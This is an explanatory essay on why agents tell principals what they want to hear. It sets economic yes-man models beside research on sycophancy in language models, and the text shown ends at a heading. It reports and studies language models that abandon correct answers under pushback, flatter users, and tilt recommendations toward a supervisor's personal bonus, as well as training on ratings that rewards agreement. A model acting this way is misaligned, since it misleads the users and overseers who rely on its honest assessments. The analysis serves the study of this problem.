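# Why agents tell principals what they want to hear, and which metrics resist it

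## What counts as a report distorted to please?

A yes-man is a subordinate who agrees with a superior whatever the facts. Economists study this behaviour as a problem between a principal and an agent. The principal is the person or body that receives a report and decides how to judge, pay or train the reporter. The agent is the person or AI system that has the information and reports it. For example, a manager is the principal and an analyst the agent, or the people who rate a chatbot's answers are the principal and the chatbot is the agent. Because the agent knows things the principal doesn't, and wants or needs the principal's approval, the report can drift towards what the principal already believes or hopes. Researchers call this sycophancy when it occurs in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

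Agreement alone is poor evidence of drift, because a principal is sometimes right and her opinion is often worth something.

### Learning from the boss and giving in to her

Suppose a boss believes, before anyone reports to her, that a project will cost 100. This is her prior belief. Her analyst collects quotes and old invoices, and from that evidence alone he would estimate 140. Economists call such evidence a signal, meaning that it gives some information about the true cost but also contains noise.

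If the boss's view and the analyst's evidence are equally reliable, and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate lies halfway, at 120. That is the analyst's honest assessment, his best estimate after weighing everything he knows, the boss's opinion included. Statisticians call it the posterior mean. With unequal sources the weights change:

honest assessment = 100 + w × (140 − 100)

Here w is the analyst's share of the total precision, and precision is the inverse of a source's variance. If the two sources are equally precise, w is 1/2 and the answer is 120. If the analyst's evidence is three times as precise as the boss's hunch, w is 3/4 and the answer is 130.

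So an analyst who reports 120 has moved 20 towards his boss without distorting anything, because he has learned from her. If he reports 105, he has gone 15 further than the evidence warrants, and that is a yes-man report. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) formally defines the same distinction. A report is sycophantic when it lies closer to the prior than the reporter's own posterior mean does, and exaggerated when it lies farther away. A report of 135 would be exaggerated, and an analyst might make one to look unusually well informed.

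Whether a report is distorted to please depends on how precise each source is and what the boss asked for. A report of 110 is a yes-man report if the boss's view and the analyst's evidence are equally precise, but an honest one if her view is three times as precise as his evidence. If she plans to do the averaging herself, the analyst should give her 140 and label it as his evidence alone. If he gives her 120 and she averages it with her own 100, she gets 110, having counted her opinion twice.

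The final invoice doesn't settle whether the report was distorted either. The project might come in at 104, which would make the report of 105 look accurate even though nothing the analyst knew supported it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, instead use the correct answer. They count it as sycophantic agreement when a language model repeats a user's false claim (that 18 − 12 is 5, say) and as genuine agreement when the claim is true. That works well for arithmetic, but it can't be applied where nobody knows the answer, and it counts agreement meant only to please as genuine if the claim happens to be true.

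Counting every change of answer as distortion can also mislead, because a model that rarely updates will seem resistant to pleasing. Shapira and colleagues gave language models factual questions together with a suggested answer, which they attributed either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were correct, and these came on questions the model had at first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, so a good part of Opus's apparent resistance to the user was a general tendency to keep its first answer.

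### Beliefs, interests and feelings

The analyst can please his boss in more than one way. In the example, he does it by staying close to what she already believes. She thinks the number is 100, so he says 105. Most research on sycophancy deals with this case.

He might instead serve her interests. Perhaps the boss privately fears the project will cost 150 but earns a bonus if the board approves it, and the board will approve nothing above 110. He would raise his estimate to match her fear but lower it to help her get the bonus. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, set up a similar situation for language models. A fictional chief executive receives a $250,000 bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million, the forecast falls $30,000 short, and cutting a research programme would add $75,000. The chief executive states no opinion on the programme, so the model has no belief to echo and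 can only work out from a document who gains. So and Imas use the term loyalty capture for cases where a reporting relationship tilts a model's recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests without any instruction to do so.

The analyst can instead report 120, the honest figure, and flatter her by praising her instinct about costs. The flattery doesn't change the estimate, so Vennemeyer and colleagues score praise separately from agreement, whether or not the claim under discussion is true.

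Management scholars made similar distinctions in their work on ingratiation long before chatbots. Chen and Cui (2026), in *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior*, list its usual tactics as praising the other person, conforming to their opinions, doing them favours and managing one's own image. The first three correspond roughly to feelings, beliefs and interests. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers on AI sycophancy by whether the model's behaviour concerned the user's positions or the user as a person, and found that most studied positions, especially factual claims. Their scheme has no separate category for interests.

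Comparing estimates will catch an analyst who shifts his estimate towards his boss's stated belief. It will catch one who shifts her estimate to earn a bonus only if somebody knows about the bonus, and it will miss a flatterer altogether.

### Distortion with and without intent

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to get something from them. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, de Mello and colleagues (2026) consulted five online dictionaries to help them measure sycophancy in chatbots. Ye and colleagues say that such definitions share the idea of insincere praise of the powerful, out of self-interest. Some questionnaires on ingratiation also include the motive. Chen and Cui, for example, asked employees about praising a supervisor "so that he/she thinks I am a good person".

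People also distort reports without clearly intending to. In experiments on the saying-is-believing effect, participants read an ambiguous profile of someone, hear in passing what their audience thinks of that person, and then describe the person to the audience in a way that fits its attitude. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) recounts that their own memory of the profile later shifts in the same direction. This is a problem for the definition based on the honest assessment. If an analyst has persuaded himself that the figure is 105, his report matches his current belief, so we have to compare it with what his evidence supports.

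Selection can produce the same result even if nobody deliberately distorts a report. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) describes this mechanism among scientists. If hiring committees reward publishing a lot, if scientists who publish a lot tend to be less rigorous, and if successful scientists pass on their methods, then methods get worse even though nobody changes their behaviour strategically. In the same way, a firm that promotes analysts its bosses find convincing could fill up with sincere but agreeable analysts.

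Training a language model is more like selection than persuasion. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. If the raters like answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree more, whether or not any developer wanted that.

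Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, conclude from this that "sycophancy" is the wrong word. They argue that a sycophant acts for a reason and a language model has no interests to advance, so we should call the model complacent and reserve moral language for developers who exploit its agreeableness to keep users. They are right that any motive may be the company's. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the company chooses in advance how its model will turn assessments into answers. But "complacent" fits other cases less well. It suggests passively accepting the user's claims, and in So and Imas's tests the chief executive had made no claim for the models to accept. The indicators Germani and Spitale propose, such as how often a model accepts a false premise, are also much the same as those sycophancy researchers already use.

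Most researchers still use the word "sycophancy" but define it without reference to motive. Ye and colleagues treat it as a pattern in outputs because experiments can rarely observe intent, and So and Imas also define their terms by what the models write.

### The dispute over the word

Leaving motive out of the definition has not produced agreement on which behaviours count as sycophantic. Alongside their review, Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, they differed widely when rating 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.960, but an average over 106 people will be stable even when any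 two of them barely agree.

Experts gave their highest rating to abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back. They also recognised slanting information towards a user's opinion, whether openly or subtly, as distortion to please. They gave lower ratings to behaviour directed at the person. Open forms such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, and subtle ones such as a deferential tone averaged only 0.14, close to neutral.

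This confusion affects how models are ranked. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and uncritical acceptance in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. Both results can be correct, since the tests measure different behaviours under one name. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues counted five main ways researchers measure sycophancy.

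*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an answer is sycophantic when three conditions hold: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages the answer's grounding in evidence, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify, and the answer need not be false. The rule is close to the test of 120 against 105, but also covers answers that contain no number. Most depends on the third condition, which calls for judgement, and Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items. A California bill, SB 1119, instead defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and choices, but leaves open which behaviours have that effect.

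### Self-report, sentiment and structure

A principal needs a metric to judge whether an agent is any good, and some sources of metrics leave more room than others for telling the principal what they want to hear.

The easiest metric to collect is self-report, in which the agent says how well it did. For example, a child tells a parent that the homework is finished. The agent controls the score completely.

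A sentiment metric records how much someone else liked the work, as when a diner gives a restaurant four stars. Flattery can raise these ratings. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the existing studies and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking. This suggests that flattery distorts a rating more the closer the rating comes to measuring whether the rater enjoyed the exchange. Verdicts from an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers, also count as sentiment because they are opinions about quality. Developers use such judges because they can grade open-ended answers in bulk without an answer key.

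A structural metric is a score computed from relations between reports, situations or records, without using anyone's statement of how good the work is. Suppose two neighbours with identical kitchens ask the same builder for a quote, and one mentions that she expects to pay about 5,000, the other about 9,000. The gap between the quotes shows how far the builder adjusts the price to the customer's expectations, and neither neighbour has to know what a kitchen ought to cost. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to language models. It asks for a probability with no opinion attached, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The third-party version controls for the opinion's value as evidence, so any further shift is due to the user having voiced it. Other structural metrics compare several agents' reports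 on one question, for instance by their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one report tells you about another.

Structure offers no guarantee of truth. A builder who knows that the neighbours compare notes can quote them both 9,000.

The general name for this problem is metric capture, which means that agents can raise their score by pleasing or manipulating, without giving more or truer information. It is a defect in a score, whereas loyalty capture is a tilt in advice. OpenAI met a case of metric capture in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that users had found flattering. Cheng and Reshidi note that the company partly blamed the weight it had given to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A captured metric is worse than a noisy one, because a noisy metric can still favor honesty in the long run. If the boss scored her analyst against final invoices,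 luck would decide many single cases, but over many projects the honest assessment would have the smallest average squared error.

Suppose she has no invoices and scores his report by its distance from her own figure of 100. The honest report of 120 is now off by 20, while the yes-man's 105 is off by only 5. She might score him this way without being vain, since her own opinion may be the only measure she has. Economists call this subjective evaluation, and *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) identifies it as the source of the worker's incentive to conform.

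## Why would an agent paid for accuracy repeat the boss's opinion?

Prendergast derives the incentive to conform from a model in which the boss wants nothing except an accurate estimate.

### How the model works

A firm earns more the more accurately it estimates some number, such as the cost of a project. A worker can collect evidence about that number, and the harder he works, the less noisy the evidence is. But the boss can't see how hard he works. On a flat salary he might do very little, so she wants to tie his pay to something that improves with effort.

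Prendergast's model assumes that the truth never comes to light in a form the firm can use, so the firm can't take the obvious approach of checking the agent's report against it. This assumption is often realistic. A board that turns down a merger will never find out what the merger would have been worth, and a manager who rejects a job applicant won't see how well the applicant would have done.

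The boss has a noisy signal of her own. If her signal and the worker's evidence both centre on the truth, careful work will usually bring his estimate closer to hers, so she pays him for closeness. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) summarises the arrangement as one in which the worker earns his reward when his report is close enough to the manager's estimate.

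This would work well if the worker had no idea what the boss thought. He would report his best estimate of the truth, because that would also be his best guess of her signal. But workers usually have some idea, because they hear remarks in meetings and remember what the boss said about the last project. Prendergast therefore gives the worker a noisy impression of the boss's signal, which the worker uses because his pay depends on matching her.

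In this model, the worker's desire to conform comes entirely from the firm's need to reward effort. The worker has no wish to be liked, and the boss doesn't enjoy agreement. The result requires a pay scheme that rewards agreement, but in Cheng and Reshidi's model, sycophancy arises without one because the principal checks confirming reports less closely.

### Evidence of 140, a report of 120

Suppose, for example, that the analyst's evidence indicates a project will cost 140. The evidence has an error variance of 400, so it typically misses the true cost by about 20, the square root of 400. The boss has her own signal, with an error variance of 1200. The analyst hasn't seen it, but he gathers from her remarks that it is about 100. His estimate of her signal has an error variance of 1600. The errors are normally distributed and independent, and nobody has any other information.

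Consider first what the analyst should believe about the cost. The hint may miss the boss's signal, and her signal may miss the cost, so as evidence about the cost the hint has an error variance of 1200 + 1600 = 2800. That is seven times the variance of his own evidence, so his own evidence gets seven times the weight:

honest assessment = 100 + 7/8 × (140 − 100) = 135

His pay, though, depends on her signal. As a guide to that, his evidence has an error variance of 400 + 1200 = 1600, because it may miss the cost and so may she. The hint also has an error variance of 1600. The two are equally good guides, so he weights them equally:

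best guess of her signal = 100 + 1/2 × (140 − 100) = 120

He reports 120, which is 15 closer to the boss's supposed opinion than his honest assessment. Better evidence would barely help. Even if he knew for certain the project would cost 140, he would report about 123, because he would still be guessing at a signal that has its own errors.

A boss who understands this can try to undo it. The report is the average of the agent's evidence and his hint, so she could double the report and subtract the hint. But she doesn't know his hint, so she has to subtract her own signal instead. If her signal is 100, the same as his hint, she calculates 2 × 120 − 100 = 140 and recovers his evidence exactly. If her signal is 130, she calculates 110, although his evidence is still 140. Her calculation is off by exactly the error in his hint, so the variance of that error, 1600, adds to the original 400, for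 a total error variance of 2000.

She then combines what she has recovered with her own signal. The table shows how accurate her final estimate is in each case.

| What the analyst reports | Error variance of his evidence, as the boss recovers it | Error variance of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| His evidence alone (140) | 400 | 300 |
| His honest assessment (135) | about 433 | about 318 |
| His best guess of her signal (120) | 2000 | 750 |
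| Nothing | – | 1200 |

In all of these cases, the boss knows how the analyst arrives at his report and corrects for it as well as anyone could, but her estimate still has two and a half times the error variance it would have if he reported only his evidence. The honest assessment also makes her estimate slightly less accurate than his evidence alone would, because it contains some of the hint.

### Effort against honesty

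The analyst can also raise his pay by studying the boss. At first, his best guess misses her signal by an average squared distance of 800. Halving the error variance of his evidence about the project would cut that to about 747, while halving the error variance of his hint about her signal would cut it to about 533. Learning about the boss therefore raises his pay five times as much as learning about the project. It also leaves her worse off, because he relies more on the sharper hint and the error variance of her final estimate rises from 750 to 900.

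She could avoid this by paying a flat salary. An analyst who earns the same whatever he reports has no reason to distort his evidence, although he has little reason to collect much of it. Suppose that on a salary he does a quick job, and his evidence has an error variance of 1200 instead of 400. He reports it honestly, and the boss's final estimate has an error variance of 600, which is lower than the 750 she gets from the careful analyst who earns a bonus for matching her. This reasoning underlies Prendergast's result that firms may do best to forgo incentive contracts so that their workers stay honest. The example depends on the salaried analyst doing some work out of habit or professional pride. If his evidence had an error variance above 2000, the boss would get a better estimate by paying the bonus.

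Before Prendergast, economists typically explained weak incentives by pointing out that bonuses expose workers to luck, and that firms have to pay most workers extra to accept the risk. By that reasoning, a worker who doesn't mind risk should have strong incentives. Prendergast finds inefficiency even with such workers, because it comes from lost information rather than risk aversion.

*Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) gives a different reason for weak incentives. Supervisors who rate subordinates by impression can reward the ones they like, so firms make pay less sensitive to ratings and follow bureaucratic rules, even when the rules clearly give a poor result in a particular case. Firms could instead check supervisors' decisions directly, but Prendergast and Topel warn that this can create yes-men, presumably because supervisors would then give the ratings the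 checker expects.

The case for weak incentives doesn't apply to every kind of reward. Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments* studies employees who compete for a promotion by making investment decisions. The employees agree too much with their supervisor's preconceptions when those are strong and little information arrives later. In the published version, Nyman and Cummins find that the firm may respond by removing the incentive altogether or by making it stronger than would otherwise be efficient. They also find that paying employees under individual contracts, without a contest, reduces the problem.

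Prendergast's third result is that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. In the example, a boss who receives the analyst's evidence undistorted gives it three quarters of the weight in her final estimate and her own signal one quarter. When she has to infer the evidence from his report of 120, its weight falls to three eighths, less than the weight of her own signal. Letting the analyst decide would be no better if she still judged him by her own opinion, because he would act on 120 without any correction.

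### Why bosses announce their opinions

In *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Prendergast's model doesn't fit the bosses of real yes-men, who typically make their opinions clear and encourage their subordinates to talk. In the model, he argues, a boss who revealed her estimate before the employee started work would lose all ability to encourage effort, so she should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. For similar reasons, if she also scores employees against each other, she should usually keep them from comparing notes.

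The example supports his logic. With no hint, the analyst reports 140, his best guess of the boss's signal. He also has more reason to be careful than he would with a hint. Doing the quick job instead of the careful one raises his average squared distance from her signal by half without the hint, from 1600 to 2400, but by only a fifth with it, from 800 to 960. If she announces her signal, he can match it perfectly without looking at the project, and she learns nothing from his report.

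Hanson offers two explanations for why bosses speak up anyway. They may need to signal dominance by showing that their subordinates cooperate fully. The explanation he develops further is that most bosses have bosses. Senior managers who can't observe the truth will judge a middle manager by the same method, comparing her opinion with their own and with other employees'. She looks incompetent if her team disagrees with her, so she makes sure the team knows what she thinks.

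If senior management judges the boss by how closely her analyst agrees with her, the hint helps her. It cuts the average squared gap between them from 1600 to 800, and an announcement would cut it to zero. She looks better because the analyst moves toward her opinion, which is also why the firm loses information.

The boss can't demand agreement too openly, because that would make her look incompetent. Hanson expects her to make a show of welcoming dissent while quietly suppressing it. Her own superior, who may have hired or promoted her, could probably find out easily but may prefer not to.

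Hanson gives no data for any of this, and one commenter on the post said that disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing where they had worked, partly because engineers wanted to look cleverer than their bosses. Hanson's theory also makes bosses sound more calculating than they need to be. A boss might share her opinion simply because it helps people do their work.

De Bettignies and Zabojnik build that benefit into a formal model. A manager, who may or may not have a private signal about a project's value, asks a worker to find out more. Telling him what she knows helps him look in the right places and saves him from rediscovering it, but it also weakens his motivation because his own effort becomes less decisive. Unlike Prendergast's worker, he gains only if the project goes ahead, which requires her final estimate to be close enough to the true value. Similarly, a clinical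 trial shows whether a drug company's design was close enough to a safe and effective drug, even if nobody ever learns what the perfect drug would have been.

The agent therefore has no reason to slant his report, but the manager sometimes does best to pretend she has no signal. She is more inclined to share her signal when it saves him a lot of work, and less inclined when it is very precise, because he would then rely on it and do less himself.

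Workers know that informed managers sometimes plead ignorance, so they hold back some effort even when a manager truly knows nothing. This hurts the manager, so if she could commit in advance, she would share information more often than she does when she decides case by case. De Bettignies and Zabojnik mention "open book" management, in which firms disclose detailed financial records to employees, as a way to make that commitment.

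So a boss who shares her opinion isn't always irrational or insecure. Sharing it can help when a later event tests the agent's estimate and the boss's knowledge is a useful guide to the work. In the situation Prendergast describes, the boss's opinion is the only test, so announcing it defeats the purpose of the bonus, and we still need an explanation like Hanson's for why she does it.

### Whether competition removes yes-men

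Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objects that the market already deals with the problem, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Governments, he argues, face at most a very weak form of this automatic feedback, so he considers yes-men a failure of government rather than of markets.

Competition punishes some of this behaviour. A chief executive who surrounds himself with flatterers out of vanity wastes his shareholders' money, and a rival without that weakness can overtake him. But the firm in Prendergast's model already knows that its workers shade their reports, corrects for it and chooses the pay scheme that earns it the most. Its rivals can't observe the truth or their workers' effort either, so they face the same choice and have no advantage that would drive it out of business.

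Profits also give feedback on a whole company, usually late. A manager can't tell from them which of last year's forty estimates an analyst shifted towards the manager's opinion. Block has a much better case where results arrive quickly and separately for each report, as with a trader's daily positions. But then the firm could pay for accuracy measured against the result, and Prendergast's assumption that the truth can't be used to set pay wouldn't hold.

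Block also overstates the contrast with government. Many civil servants earn fixed salaries that don't depend on matching a superior's estimate, and in Prendergast's model a fixed salary is what keeps workers honest. Promotion could bring back the pressure to agree, as it does for the employees Nyman and Cummins describe. The lack of a profit signal doesn't settle which sector has more yes-men.

Some evidence suggests that private firms haven't solved the problem. Keil's *Yes Men* draws on 14 studies, published over 15 years, of how staff report on projects. It concludes that corporate America has yet to work out how to deal with people who are afraid to give their superiors bad news. This counts against the idea that bankruptcies have cleared yes-men out of the private sector, though it doesn't show that companies do worse than governments. Fear of upsetting a superior is also a broader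 motive than the one Prendergast describes.

People in a market may also share the delusion that the market is supposed to correct. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who feel pleasure or pain when they think about their future, and who choose how to interpret and recall public news about it. Bénabou uses the model to study collective denial in both organisations and markets. Hanson similarly argues that chief executives, who have no formal boss, still work hard to impress investors, customers and suppliers. Most of those people also answer to somebody, and once they are tied to a firm they want others to think well of it.

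### Integrity contracts

A firm that found a better contract would escape the dilemma and gain an advantage over its competitors. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that such contracts exist. Under their "integrity contracts", the worker makes the effort and reports his information truthfully. The firm achieves the first best, the result it could get if it observed his effort and evidence directly. If they are right, Prendergast's trade-off between effort and honesty comes from the firm's choice of contract, not from subjective evaluation itself.

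The analyst's example shows how this can work. His problem was that he had one number to report and two things to say. He knew what his evidence indicated, and he had an idea of what the boss thought. Under the old scheme he had to blend them himself to earn his bonus. A better contract asks for the two numbers separately: "my evidence says 140, and I think you believe 100." The firm then does the blending, with the same equal weights that he would have used:

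predicted signal = 1/2 × reported evidence + 1/2 × reported hint = 120

It sets his pay by how close this prediction comes to the boss's actual signal:

pay = fixed amount − b × (her signal − predicted signal)²

Here b is the penalty rate. Reporting 140 and 100 truthfully gives a prediction of 120, which is the best possible from what he knows, so he can't raise his expected pay by lying. The boss ignores his hint, because she already knows her own signal, and believes the evidence he reports. Her final estimate has an error variance of 300, the same as if he had never had a hint.

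The penalty also gives the analyst a reason to work carefully. The average squared gap is 800 if he gathers evidence carefully and 960 if he does a quick job. At $5 per unit, being careful therefore saves him an average of $800 in penalties (5 × 160), which is just enough if the extra effort costs him the equivalent of $800. He still loses $4,000 on average in penalties, so the firm adds that amount to his fixed pay to offset the loss.

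This does expose him to large swings in pay that depend partly on the boss's errors. Someone who cares only about average pay won't mind, but most people would want compensation for the risk. The firm may also be unable to deduct more than he earns. De Bettignies and Zabojnik treat such a lower limit on pay as one reason managers can't simply buy the effort they want.

The contract also depends on the boss's commitment. Only she knows her signal, and the analyst's pay falls as it moves away from the prediction. After hearing his report, she could save money by claiming that she had believed 60 all along. Writing her figure down beforehand stops her from adjusting it to his answer, but she could still write down a false one. She needs a reason to be honest, or at least no reason to lie, which is easier to arrange if the savings don't go to her. She must also not punish the analyst in other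 ways for telling her that he thinks she is wrong by 40. Protecting this year's bonus does little to reassure him if she decides next year's promotions.

The firm also has to know how reliable everyone's information is. The equal weights are correct only because the error variances are 400, 1200 and 1600. Suppose the firm greatly overestimates the error variance of the analyst's hint, putting it at 4800. It will give his evidence three quarters of the weight and turn his truthful numbers into a prediction of 130. He knows that 120 is a better guess, so he has a reason to lie again. He could report his evidence as about 127, or keep it at 140 and pretend to think that the boss believes 60. The second lie doesn't harm the boss's estimate, but she can't tell which lie he chose.

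Economists often run into this difficulty when they compare theory with practice. In *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, Glover observes that even simple models of one principal and one agent can produce complicated optimal contracts. He looks for theories that better explain the institutions people actually use.

Even with full commitment and known variances, the contract in this example gives the analyst no reason to tell the truth. If he reported evidence of 120 and a hint of 120, the prediction would still be 120 and his expected pay would be the same. No other pay rule that relies on the boss's signal could fix this, because an analyst who had seen 120 and 120 would have the same beliefs about her signal as one who had seen 140 and 100. Economists commonly assume that an agent with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth, and the first best in this example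 depends on that assumption. If the analyst thinks the boss would be even slightly happier to hear that his evidence agrees with her, he will report 120 for both.

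## When does wanting to look reliable lead to agreement?

Prendergast's analyst shades his report because his pay depends on matching his boss. Many agents aren't paid this way but still care what the principal thinks of them, because that determines whether she will consult them again. Economists call this a reputational concern. In some models, wanting to look reliable leads an agent to tell people what they already believe, while in others it leads him to exaggerate or to avoid one particular answer.

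### Wanting a different decision

An agent's report can be unreliable even when he doesn't care what the principal thinks of him. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the agent only wants the principal to make a different decision from the one she would prefer.

Suppose a department needs somewhere between nothing and $100,000, with every amount equally likely, and only the department head knows how much. The finance director wants to grant exactly what the department needs, but the head wants $10,000 more. The director can't check the head's figures. If she believed them, he would overstate the need by $10,000. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and in the end she couldn't believe any exact figure.

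A vaguer message can still be credible. If the head tells her only whether the need is below or above $30,000, she grants the midpoint of that range, either $15,000 or $65,000. A head who needs exactly $30,000 would like $40,000, and both grants miss that by $25,000, so he doesn't care which he gets. He prefers the smaller grant if he needs less than $30,000 and the larger one if he needs more, so he has no reason to lie.

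He can't be more specific than that. In this example, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times his bias, or $40,000. Ranges of $30,000 and $70,000 just fit, but three ranges would need more than $120,000 in total. If his bias were $25,000, the second range would have to be $100,000 wider than the first, which would leave no room for a first range, and she would learn nothing from his message.

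The head's average grant is $50,000, the same as if he had told the truth, but she allocates the money less well. Crawford and Sobel find that the agent reveals only a range under fairly general conditions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the result stands.

The head's message loses detail, but it isn't slanted towards what the finance director believes. An agent usually slants his message that way only if he cares what she thinks of him.

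### Confirming the expected answer

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) is the best-known model in which concern for reputation produces agreement. As Cheng and Reshidi describe it, a news source reports which of two claims is true, and its readers, who already think one is more likely, try to judge how good the source is.

Suppose readers are 80% sure that a company's accounts are sound. A perfect journalist would report that they are sound 80% of the time. A weaker journalist, whose evidence is right 70% of the time and who reports it truthfully, would report that they are sound only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). So a report that the accounts are sound is evidence that the journalist is good. If readers start out thinking that he is equally likely to be perfect or weak, a report of sound accounts raises the chance that he is perfect from 50% to 56%, and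 a report of fraud lowers it to 34%.

The weaker journalist therefore gains by suppressing some of his evidence of fraud. If he suppressed a little under half of it, he would report that the accounts are sound 80% of the time, and no one could tell from his reports alone that he was the weaker journalist.

He could defend himself by pointing out that the accounts are probably sound. Even after finding evidence of fraud, he should be 63% confident that they are, because his readers' prior belief is stronger than his evidence. If his readers want his best guess, "sound" is an honest answer. But if they weigh the evidence themselves, as the analyst's boss might, they need him to report it.

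Being honest still doesn't help this journalist, even if the truth always comes out later. A perfect journalist never makes mistakes, so any error would show that he isn't one, and "sound" is still his safer answer. If his evidence were right 90% of the time, signs of fraud would make fraud 69% likely, and he would do better to report it. The prospect of being found out encourages journalists to report their evidence honestly only when it is strong enough to outweigh what readers already believe.

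### The fear of looking biased

An agent may also worry that the principal will doubt his motives. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but knows that she suspects him of bias. Morris's leading example is a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism but recommends it anyway for fear of seeming racist.

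The same thing can happen to a financial adviser. Some advisers are salesmen with surplus shares to get rid of, and they recommend those shares whatever the evidence. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, an adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and an investor thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest or a salesman. If an honest adviser recommends the share and it does well, her confidence in his honesty still falls from 50% to 43%, because a salesman was more likely to recommend it. If it does badly, her confidence falls to 20%. If he warns her against it, she becomes certain that he is honest, even if the share then does well.

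In Morris's model, an adviser who wants only to help the principal may still mislead her today so that she will listen to him tomorrow. In this example, that would be worth doing only if the next decision mattered about twelve times as much as the present one. A wish to be useful later is therefore a fairly weak reason to lie here, though an adviser who also fears for his job has a stronger one.

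Once the investor expects honest advisers to hold back good recommendations, a warning carries less information. A false warning then does less harm today, so it becomes more tempting. Morris shows that if the future matters enough, the advice conveys no information.

This adviser avoids the answer that a biased adviser would give. He isn't repeating the investor's opinion, since she began with no view about the share. If she were hoping to buy, his fear of looking biased would presumably lead him to disappoint her.

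The result depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. If the investor thought the adviser equally likely to be biased for or against the share, honest advice could survive in this two-answer example, although Morris expects that advisers with more than two possible answers would cluster in the middle. Honesty can also survive if the adviser can later prove what evidence he had. Suspicion also restrains some biased advisers and helps the investor find out whom to trust, and Morris finds that these benefits can outweigh the lost information.

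### Forecasters who hedge and forecasters who exaggerate

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that economic forecasters don't necessarily publish honest forecasts, even though everyone later learns the outcome.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A forecaster's private evidence indicates 4% and is as precise as the common view, so his honest forecast is 3%. If the market assumes that he is honest, it can work out from the 3% that his evidence indicated 4%, and later judge his ability by comparing that evidence with actual growth.

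But the forecaster himself expects growth of 3%, so he would look better if people thought his evidence had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, he forecasts 2.5%, halfway between 3% and the common view of 2%. He shifts his forecast towards what people already believe because he wants his evidence to look accurate.

A market that understands this won't take 2.5% at face value, so the forecaster has the same problem as the head of department. No exact forecast is credible, and he can communicate only part of what he knows. In one possible outcome, he effectively tells the market only whether his evidence is above or below 2%, and the market reads this as a forecast of 2.56% or 1.44%. His forecasts no longer lean towards the common view, but they are less informative, with an error variance of 0.68 against 0.5 for honest forecasts.

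This hedging depends on the forecaster knowing no more about his own ability than the market does. A skilled forecaster's estimates depart further from the common view because he has better reason to trust his evidence. So a forecaster who knows how good he is can be tempted to exaggerate how far he differs from that view to look skilled.

Contests encourage exaggeration too. Suppose a newspaper gives a prize to the most accurate of a very large number of forecasters, all with equally precise evidence. Most of them will stay fairly close to 2%, so a forecaster whose evidence points to 4% would share the prize with fewer rivals if an unusual result proved him right. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, he forecasts about 3.24%, giving up a little accuracy for a better chance of winning alone.

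Past forecasts can help distinguish these cases. Honest forecasters' errors can't be predicted from their forecasts, whereas forecasters who exaggerate tend to make their high forecasts too high and their low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that two studies of actual forecasts found a strong pattern of exaggeration. They take this to support the contest theory, but forecasters who know their own ability and want to show it off could produce the same pattern. Real forecasters may well face several pressures at once, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, contests and bias in a single model.

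A simple remedy, in theory, is for the market to commit in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors. The honest forecast of 3% is then the best one. But an observer who wants to know how skilled a forecaster is will find it hard to ignore how bold he was. The remedy also doesn't help Prendergast's boss, who never learns the outcome.

### Selling an AI model as reliable

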